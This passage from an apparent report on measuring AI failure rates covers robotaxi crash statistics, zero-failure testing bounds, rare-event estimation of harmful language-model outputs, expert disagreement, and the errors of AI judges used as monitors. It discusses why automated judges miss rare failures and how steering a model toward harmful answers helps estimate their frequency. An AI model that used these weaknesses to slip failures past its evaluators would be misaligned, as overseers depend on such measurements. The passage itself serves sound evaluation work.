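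A bank eventually learns whether its prediction about a loan was right, because the loan either defaults or does not. No comparable outcome shows whether a chatbot's explanation was misleading, which is a practical reason to treat the chatbot separately. The lack of such feedback also makes testing more necessary, and rapid change is a reason to test more often.

The Bank of England's principles for model risk management, SS1/23, remain broader than SR 26-2. They define a model's output as quantitative or qualitative, so they can cover a system that writes text, whereas SR 26-2 covers only methods that produce "quantitative estimates". The British principles took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. They call for independent validation and continued performance monitoring, but they do not set a maximum failure rate either. Except for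 trading risk, bank regulators in both countries let banks choose the limits, and the US regulators have recently asked for less.

### Crashes per million miles

Failure rates are easier to measure for driverless cars than for chatbots, because a crash usually leaves damage and the operator knows how far its cars have driven. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In 2025, it narrowed the order, for instance by exempting driverless-car crashes that caused no injury and less than $1,000 of damage.

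The order produces a count of crashes but not the miles driven. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate a rate. Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, did this in two peer-reviewed studies. The first, published in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars had about 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same places.

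The second study, published by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles up to the end of January that year. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmark that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. At intersections, they had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more frequent than in the benchmark.

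The human rate was harder to establish than Waymo's. A national average would include rural motorways where the robotaxis did not drive, so the researchers matched the benchmark to the same cities, road types and kinds of vehicle. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes to the police, including roughly a third of those that cause injury, by NHTSA's estimate. Researchers can correct for this by raising the human rate, but the size of the correction is an estimate, and a larger correction makes the robotaxis look safer.

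Another choice is whether to count every crash or only those for which the car was responsible. Kusano and colleagues counted every crash, including those in which another driver ran into a stationary robotaxi. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared the robotaxis with human drivers on liability claims, which depend on who was to blame. In 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims, against about 78 expected for human drivers, and two injury claims, against 26 expected. Waymo did better than human drivers by both methods, which makes the result more convincing, although the company took part in both studies.

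These studies come closest to reporting a failure rate for AI. They define failure clearly, measure exposure, give a confidence interval and include a comparison that matters to the public. The failures happened in ordinary use rather than in a test, and companies must report them by law. By contrast, the benefits agency has only its 5,000 test conversations, and nobody knows how often human advisers wrongly refuse a carer.

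Even so, no regulator set a crash-rate limit beforehand, and Waymo publishes its mileage by choice. The results apply to one company in the cities it chose, and they average over many versions of its software. The 56.7 million miles are also far too few to compare fatal crashes, because at the US average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over that distance.

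The count also depends on honest reports. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, another operator. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Someone who only counted crashes would have recorded one crash started by another driver and missed the dragging, which was the robotaxi's worst mistake.

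### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for driverless cars. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act does not express this standard as a number of crashes per million miles.

The British standard is stricter than the benchmark in the Waymo studies, which includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose all drivers together have 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, and careful and competent ones have 1.5 (an invented figure). A driverless car with a rate of 2.0 would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but would fail the British test.

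Crash records do not separate careful and competent drivers from others, so there is no recorded figure for them. Waymo's researchers have tried to approximate such a driver with a computer model of someone who is never impaired and always watches the road. In simulations of fatal crashes from Arizona, the modelled driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This comparison is closer to the British standard than crash statistics are, but its result depends on how quickly the researchers assume an attentive person reacts.

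British law already uses the standard of a competent and careful driver to decide whether someone has driven carelessly. A court applies it to the specific driving in question, so a motorist cannot use 20 years without a crash as a defence. If regulators treat driverless cars the same way, a low crash rate will not excuse a car that drags a pedestrian along the road. They would have to examine each serious incident as well as the crash rate.

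## How much testing a failure rate requires

Waymo had driven enough miles to compare injury crashes but not deaths. In general, the rarer a failure has to be, the more tests a provider needs before it can claim that its system meets the limit, and some limits would require more tests than a provider can run.

### The rule of three

Suppose the benefits agency tests *n* conversations, drawn independently at random, and finds no wrongful refusals. If the true failure rate is *p*, each conversation goes right with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them go right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would have a probability of only 5%:

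$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. European drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

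| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time to read the clean trials, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 | 2,500 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | About 3 billion | About 4.7 billion | 250 million hours |

Most providers can afford the testing needed to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, and a large provider can afford it for 0.01%, but none could check three billion conversations by hand.

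The formula does not include the number of users, so about 3,000 test conversations without a wrongful refusal support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate whether the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a year or 100 million. But at 100 million conversations, a 0.1% failure rate means 100,000 wrongful refusals a year, so a provider with more users may need a stricter limit and therefore a larger test.

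### When the test finds failures

If the agency finds *k* failures, the upper confidence bound is the value of *p* that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer when the true rate is *p*. With no failures, it reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 6 failures in the agency's 5,000 conversations, solving for *p* gives 0.24%, the bound in the agency's statement. If the agency had found no failures, the bound would have been 0.06%.

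The agency has to decide before the test how many failures it will allow. Suppose it plans to require 2,995 conversations without a failure, but finds one failure and extends the test to 4,740 conversations in the hope of finding no more. An assistant whose true failure rate was exactly 0.1% would then have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the agency instead repeated the whole test up to 14 times, the same assistant would be more likely than not to pass at least once, and the agency could publish that result and leave out the others.

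A good system can also fail a small test. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 conversations without a failure. Allowing six failures in about 11,840 conversations protects the public equally well and raises the assistant's chance of passing to 62%. A provider that can run only the minimum test therefore needs a failure rate far below the limit to have a good chance of passing. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

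### Related tests count for less

These calculations assume independent trials. Suppose the agency reaches 3,000 conversations by writing 300 scripts and running each one ten times. If the assistant fails on a script once, it will probably fail on it again, so repeat runs add less information than new scripts would.

The size of the loss depends on the correlation *r* between two runs of the same script. It is 0 if the result of one run gives no information about the other, and 1 if the two always have the same result. Let *v* be the variance of a single trial, a measure of how much its result varies by chance. The number of failures in a group of *m* related trials then has the variance

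$$mv + m(m-1)rv = mv\,[1+(m-1)r]$$

For independent trials it would be *mv*. The correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, so *n* related trials are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

With ten runs per script and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same script, the agency's 3,000 conversations provide about as much information as 811 independent ones. If none of them fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 0.37% on the failure rate. The agency would need about 11,100 conversations without a failure to support a limit of 0.1%. If the correlation is 1, the original 3,000 conversations are equivalent to only 300 independent trials and can support a limit of 1%.

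The correlation is high when a few prompts cause most of the failures, which seems to be common in language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Running one wording a thousand times can therefore measure its failure rate precisely but still give a poor estimate of the rate across the questions the public asks.

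A test with no failures also gives the agency no way to estimate *r*, because it has none to cluster. The cautious choice is to count each script once. Adding scripts helps only if they differ in substance, and 3,000 scripts made from one template by changing the names may count as closer to one script than to 3,000.

### Limits that testing cannot reach

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars, using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Human drivers have 2.8 injury crashes per million miles in the places where Waymo operates, so about a million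 miles without one would be enough to make the same claim about injury crashes.

Aviation's limit of one in a billion is much harder to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear in a test of one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

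Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to about 16 months. Language models partly fit this description, because a provider can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli also pointed out that someone has to check whether each answer is correct, which may take much longer than producing it. Generating 30,000 conversations with the benefits assistant is easy, but reading them takes a year and a half of someone's working time.

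Even when each fault is fixed as it appears, the total testing time can grow faster than the average wait for the next failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined test data from a command and control system and found that total testing time was 22 times that wait after the 40th failure and 70 times after the 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

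A fix may also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long run without failure seems to justify confidence in a fix. If the agency finds a wrongful refusal in conversation 2,900 and corrects the prompt, it therefore cannot count the earlier 2,899 conversations as clean trials of the new version.

A provider also cannot easily establish a failure rate of one in a billion by multiplying the higher failure rates of separate components. If an AI system and its guard each fail once in 30,000 uses, they fail together about once in a billion uses if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli found that experiments cannot establish independence at this level, even for programs written by separate teams. Two language models trained on similar text seem even less likely to fail independently.

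Littlewood and Strigini still considered it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers treat the rest of the risk numerically. They concluded that engineers should design systems that do not depend on reliability they cannot demonstrate. Sizewell B did this by limiting the requirement on its software to one failure per 1,000 demands, which about 4,600 failure-free tests can demonstrate at 99% confidence. Sifakis (2026) likewise holds in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee failure rates near 10⁻⁸ per hour for autonomous systems that need them.

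### What Bayesian methods add

The confidence level of an upper bound describes how often, over many tests, the method would give a bound below the true failure rate. People often want the probability that this particular system meets its limit instead, which a Bayesian analysis can supply. The tester assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, called the prior, and then updates these probabilities with the results.

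If the tester considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand, the 95% bound after a clean test is again almost exactly 3/*n*. The same prior gives a useful prediction. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *n* will also be clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1}\approx\frac12$$

So 3,000 clean conversations justify only about an even bet on the next 3,000.

A Bayesian analysis requires fewer tests only when the tester uses evidence from outside the tests. Suppose engineers know that the assistant fails 1% of the time if its link to the eligibility calculator has a certain defect, and 0.01% of the time otherwise. The agency thinks there is a 10% chance of the defect, while a carers' charity says 50%. After 300 clean conversations, the agency should put the chance of the defect at 0.6% and the charity at 4.8%. A few hundred more clean conversations would bring both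 close to zero.

That agreement depends on having enough tests. At a failure rate of one in a billion, no affordable test would make the two agree, and almost all the confidence would have to come from the prior. The agency might also count 2,000 failure-free conversations with last year's version as evidence about the new one and run only 1,000 more, but that assumes the two versions fail equally often. A regulator who accepts a Bayesian figure should therefore ask for the prior and the reasons for it, and check how the result changes under a more pessimistic prior.

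### Levy and Perl's certificate

For the certificate that Levy and Perl propose, the authority that sets the acceptable failure probability also fixes a range of variation in the inputs, such as glare or sensor noise, within which the system must keep working. The provider would then test the system with two existing statistical tools. The first, RoMA, examines one input at a time:

1. It makes many small random changes to the input, such as an image of a pedestrian.
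2. For each altered image, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, and transforms them if they do not.
4. It uses the fitted normal curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would exceed a set confidence threshold.

The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images in one category, averages the results, and adds a margin of error.

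The proposal usefully separates the policy decision about how much failure to accept from the measurement of failure. The tools also need no access to the model's internals, so an outsider could repeat the test.

But gRoMA cannot support the limit that Levy and Perl use in their example, 10⁻⁹. It calculates its margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of numbers between 0 and 1. If *p* is the true average, *p̂* the measured one and *t* the margin, then

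$$P(p-\hat p\ge t)\le e^{-2nt^2}$$

For 99% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.01. With a margin of 10⁻⁹, this gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 100}{2\times(10^{-9})^2}\approx 2.3\times10^{18}$$

At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Even then, the system could pass only with a measured failure rate of zero, because the margin would equal the whole limit. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many trials because it does not account for failures being rare. The zero-failure calculation requires 4.6 billion trials at the same confidence, which is 500 million times fewer but still impractical. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative and say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not calculate it for their own target.

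The evidence for RoMA's accuracy has the same problem of scale. On networks of 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, its estimates were within 1% of the true values. In a test on text with random typing errors, it estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. These results are good for a failure rate of about 5%, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of 10⁻⁹.

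RoMA uses far fewer samples because it extrapolates along the normal curve, on which a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the average. No ordinary sample contains data that far out. If the network always fails on one altered image in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 would miss those images 90% of the time, and the fitted curve could still indicate a tiny risk. Levy and Perl concede that RoMA could certify an unsafe system this way. They also report that language models' scores often fail the check for a normal distribution when the text contains random typing errors. Their remedy is to choose a different kind of variation for which the scores pass, but the certificate then doesn't cover typing errors, which real users make.

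gRoMA measures failures per image, but the limit in the example is per hour of operation. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if any misread image counts as a failure, the limit per image is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. gRoMA also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. A detector that missed one pedestrian in 20 under normal conditions could still get an excellent score, because the calculation would leave out those pedestrians.

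Levy and Perl present their example, an automatic emergency braking system, as a proof of concept. They describe how a test would proceed but give no results, so the example does not show that any braking system can earn the certificate. The first half of the proposal would work better with a modest limit and a simpler test. An authority could limit wrongful refusals to 0.1% and require an exact binomial bound on their rate, calculated from a random sample of conversations.

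### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A failure rate of one in a million is hard to test, but it can matter a great deal in a widely used system. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, one harmful reply in a million would mean about 2,500 harmful replies daily. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such rates from fewer samples, although *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

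One approach is to make the failure more common and then correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues modify a model's internal activity so that it answers harmful requests more readily, and sample *k* answers from this unsafe version. They estimate the original model's rate as

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *h* is 1 if the answer *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the model being tested to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This technique is called importance sampling.

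The researchers asked five small open models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it produced only its most predictable reply. With 10,000 random replies per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Importance sampling matched the rates from these 10,000 replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary replies would usually contain no such failure.

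The comparison becomes weak for the rarest failures. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues left out questions that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 attempts. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too small for the experiment to confirm. The method also requires access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge to recognise harmful answers.

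Liu and colleagues estimate the failure rate without building an unsafe version of the model. Their method pauses the model partway through its replies, copies the unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure, and drops some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the final estimate is correct on average. They tested the method on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Over 40 runs, the average estimates from the best versions of the method were within 1% to 4% of that figure.

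That result is less accurate than it sounds, because the spread between runs was larger than the estimate, and a provider who made a single run could be far off. The figure used for comparison came from about a million ordinary samples, which contained only 13 toxic stories, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.7 and 2.1 in 100,000. At its best, the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. That would reduce 30,000 tests to 15,000, but it would also reduce three billion only to 1.5 billion, which is still impractical.

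Both methods start from a fixed prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead estimated how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next word or word fragment. They used tiny models with one to four layers, so they could run about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the models' internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

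*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a later study on the same data, reports that importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs because it found no input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates using the known true probabilities, which a provider would not have. An older extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common steps, much as one chance in a million is six successive chances of one in ten. Its estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from one output to another. An overestimate of residual risk is usually safer than an estimate of zero, so the least biased method is not necessarily the best one for a regulator.

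A provider also needs to know what will happen when far more people use the system than took part in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the riskiest prompts in a test set. For each prompt, they estimate the probability *p* that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Extending the line gives about 4.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

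Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on older Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes for this task, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. The researchers also assumed that testing and later use drew on the same kinds of prompts.

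Accuracy to within a factor of ten is impressive for an event that nobody has yet observed, but it is too coarse to decide whether a system meets a limit. A forecast of 0.1% could mean anything from 0.01% to 1%. The forecast also lacks the guarantee of an upper confidence bound. A provider could use it to decide which prompts to investigate before launch, but would still need ordinary random testing to support the failure rate it reports.

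## Counting failures when outputs are open-ended

Testing can only produce a failure rate if somebody can read a conversation and tell whether the system failed. That is fairly easy for a wrongful refusal, because the agency can run the carer's details through its eligibility calculator and compare the results. But suppose the carer also asks what would happen if she took a part-time job. Every sentence in the assistant's four-paragraph reply is true, but the reply never mentions that she has to report her earnings. One adviser considers this a serious failure, another thinks the answer is incomplete but acceptable, and a third sees nothing wrong.

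Premise 3 of the argument for failure rates was that providers can measure them well enough for the figures to be useful. A critic could reply that most uses of generative AI resemble the question about the job. If experts don't agree on what a failure is, a larger test doesn't help, because reading 50,000 answers would only measure the advisers' opinions more precisely. AI agents add another difficulty because they can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, such as by opening files they had no permission to read. The FDA's idea of assessing generative AI somewhat as clinicians are assessed addresses the same worry.

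The critic's objection combines four problems. Experts may disagree about what counts as a failure, the failure rate depends on the denominator the provider chooses, the AI models that check the outputs make mistakes, and a single rate can mix trivial failures with serious ones.

### Do experts agree on what went wrong?

Most of the evidence on agreement between evaluators comes from medicine. In the IDx-DR trial, graders could establish one right answer for each patient. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) points out that good medical advice can take many forms, so evaluators of a language model have no single text to check its advice against. It cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. They had the same guidelines and transcripts, but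 their agreement was only slight to fair, so the AI auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgement the researchers used.

In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers planted errors in medical answers and asked 12 clinical reviewers whether each error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers examined each of 117 cases and agreed on 81 of them, or 69.2%. That sounds respectable, but the reviewers said yes about 80% of the time, and two people who said yes at random that often would agree on 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

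$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these reviewers, kappa is about 0.03.

Kappa can also be misleading, because it falls when nearly all the answers are the same. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), experts rated an AI system that played patients for students. Their agreement on whether its replies kept to the script was close to zero by this kind of measure, because they thought almost all of them did.

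Percentage agreement is no better when failures are rare. If two reviewers each read the same 1,000 notes and flag five, with no overlap, they agree on 99% of the notes without agreeing on a single failure. F1 is more useful. For two reviewers, it is twice the number of flags they share divided by the total number of flags from both, so here it is zero. *CARE* (2026), a study of AI-written medical summaries, reports F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.80 for pairs of clinicians looking for sentences that the source did not support. At 0.44, fewer than half of one clinician's flags would typically match the other's.

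Raters also disagree when they judge the work of human clinicians. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), pairs of physicians rated the care in 1,387 cases. The pairs agreed 78% of the time on how well the clinician took the patient's history, but only 66% to 69% of the time on tests, diagnosis and treatment.

Experts agree more when the question is narrower. The reviewers in *When Rubrics Fail* agreed strongly that wrong doses could change treatment. They disagreed mostly about four types of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, unnecessary extra diagnoses and excessive urgency. Without these, agreement rises to 84%. A provider could therefore get a more reliable rate by leaving out the disputed types, but that rate would exclude invented evidence, which many patients would want to know about.

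Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest treating factual criteria differently from matters of judgement. If reviewers disagree about whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has made a mistake, and a further review can settle it. But clinicians can reasonably differ on whether a note is complete enough, and a report should show that disagreement.

The agency could do this by publishing a range. Suppose three advisers read the same 5,000 conversations for misleading advice. At least one of them flags 60 conversations, at least two flag 12, and all three flag 4. The failure rate is 1.2%, 0.24% or 0.08%, depending on how many advisers have to agree. Only the first is above the agency's limit of 0.5%, so the agency has to choose the rule before it sees the results. The rule also mattered in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), where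 three radiologists reviewed each study. Requiring a consensus lowered the share of AI-written reports with a critical error from 4.6% to 3.1%.

Disagreement among experts limits how precise a failure rate can be, though the rate is still meaningful. If reasonable reviewers produce rates anywhere from 0.08% to 1.2%, a confidence interval calculated from one reviewer's count is far too narrow.

### Wrong out of what?

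Even if everyone agrees on the mistakes, the same mistakes can produce very different rates. Suppose the agency checks every factual claim in 1,000 conversations, in 250 of which the assistant also fills in a form for the claimant:

| Unit | Number checked | Number with a mistake | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 40,000 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Answer | 8,000 | 150 | 1.9% |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
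| Completed form | 250 | 50 | 20% |

The assistant can lower a rate per claim by adding true but useless sentences. The rate also counts only false claims and misses important omissions, so it would not include the missing advice about reporting earnings.

Changing the unit can also change which system looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares some older models on real ChatGPT use:

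| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-4o has a slightly higher failure rate than o3 per claim but a slightly lower one per response. o3's failure rate is nearly three times that of gpt-5-thinking per claim and more than four times per response.

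For agents, the task is usually the best unit, since a mistake at one step can make every later step wrong. Failure rates look much higher when counted per task, because every part has to be right. GDP.pdf, a test in which models answer questions about long professional documents, counts a task as passed only if the answer meets every criterion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. A model with a score this low may still get most details right. If each task had 13 criteria and a model met each one 92% of the time, independently, it would pass only about a third of the tasks.

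Another way to change a rate is to leave some of the exposure out of the denominator. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its highest effort setting. A reader could easily conclude that the model gets 59% of questions wrong. But the figure comes from a test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes, and its denominator excludes every question the model answered correctly:

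$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

Here are two invented models that each face 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 300 |
| Wrong | 177 | 210 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 123 | 490 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 30% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 17.7% | 21% |

Model B has about half the hallucination rate of model A but gives more wrong answers. The hallucination rate is useful for checking whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly. A user who wants to know how often to expect a wrong answer needs the share of all questions answered wrongly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates listed by Artificial Analysis, at 8%, probably because it declines many questions rather than because it can answer many correctly.

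Neither rate would apply directly to the benefits assistant. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures what a model can recall without tools or documents, but the assistant has a calculator and the agency's rules.

OpenAI's own figures for the earlier GPT-6 Astra were far lower. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first published a hallucination rate of 4.2%, changed it to 2%, and restored 4.2% by the next day. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a rate of 51% for the same model on AA-Omniscience. The figures come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other, but outsiders can't tell how they relate. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation gave barely any details about its test and left out the number of items. The change from 4.2% to 2% would be about two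 answers on a 100-item test and 220 on a 10,000-item test.

The choice of denominator is the easiest of the four problems to fix. A provider can use the unit in which people suffer the harm, which for the agency is probably a benefit claim, and publish the counts so that others can calculate the other rates.

### When an AI model does the checking

People can't read everything these systems write. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one company whose software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week. Many providers therefore use an automated judge, an AI model that decides whether another system's output is a failure. As with medical devices, sensitivity (here, the share of real failures the judge flags) and specificity (the share of acceptable outputs it passes) can describe the judge's errors.

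Suppose 0.1% of the assistant's conversations contain a failure, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 conversations, it would produce these results on average:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags about 1.1% of conversations, which is 11 times the true failure rate, and only about one flag in twelve is a real failure. A judge that is right on 99% of acceptable conversations still produces mostly false alarms, because acceptable conversations far outnumber failures.

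The flagged rate is the sum of the real failures the judge catches and its false alarms. If θ is the true failure rate, then

$$\text{flagged rate}=\text{sensitivity}\times\theta+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta=\frac{\text{flagged rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

For the agency, the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%, which is the correct answer. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the result. With this judge, a limit of 0.5% on real failures becomes about 1.4% on flags.

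Both methods are weak because they depend on the judge's error rates, which the agency estimates by having people label a sample. If the agency put the specificity at 99.1% instead of 99%, the formula would give a failure rate of 0.21%, and at 98.9% it would give a negative rate. To know the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the agency would need people to label about 38,000 acceptable conversations, and the judge was meant to save them that work.

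Calibration samples are usually much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether points from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a check on 164 pairs, the model wrongly called 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their confidence intervals, but a judge with such an uncertain false-positive rate could not help anyone estimate a failure rate of 0.1%.

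Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than people do, if both methods use the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, the failure rate must be above about 1%. Below that, the agency would get a more precise estimate by having its advisers read random conversations instead of using the judge. None of the seven judges they tested on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, although one did on an easier benchmark. Judges are therefore most useful for measuring common failures, but the failures that regulators worry about most tend to be rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable with a poor judge, whose sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%, because the formula then divides by a number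 close to zero.

### Failures that judges miss

A provider may defend its judge by reporting how often the judge agrees with experts. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians checked a judge on 79 answers to questions about health records. The judge agreed with the majority of the physicians on 96.2% of the answers, more often than the physicians agreed with each other. But the researchers had chosen the answers to include plenty of each kind of error, so the result gives little information about how the judge would perform when one answer in a thousand is wrong.

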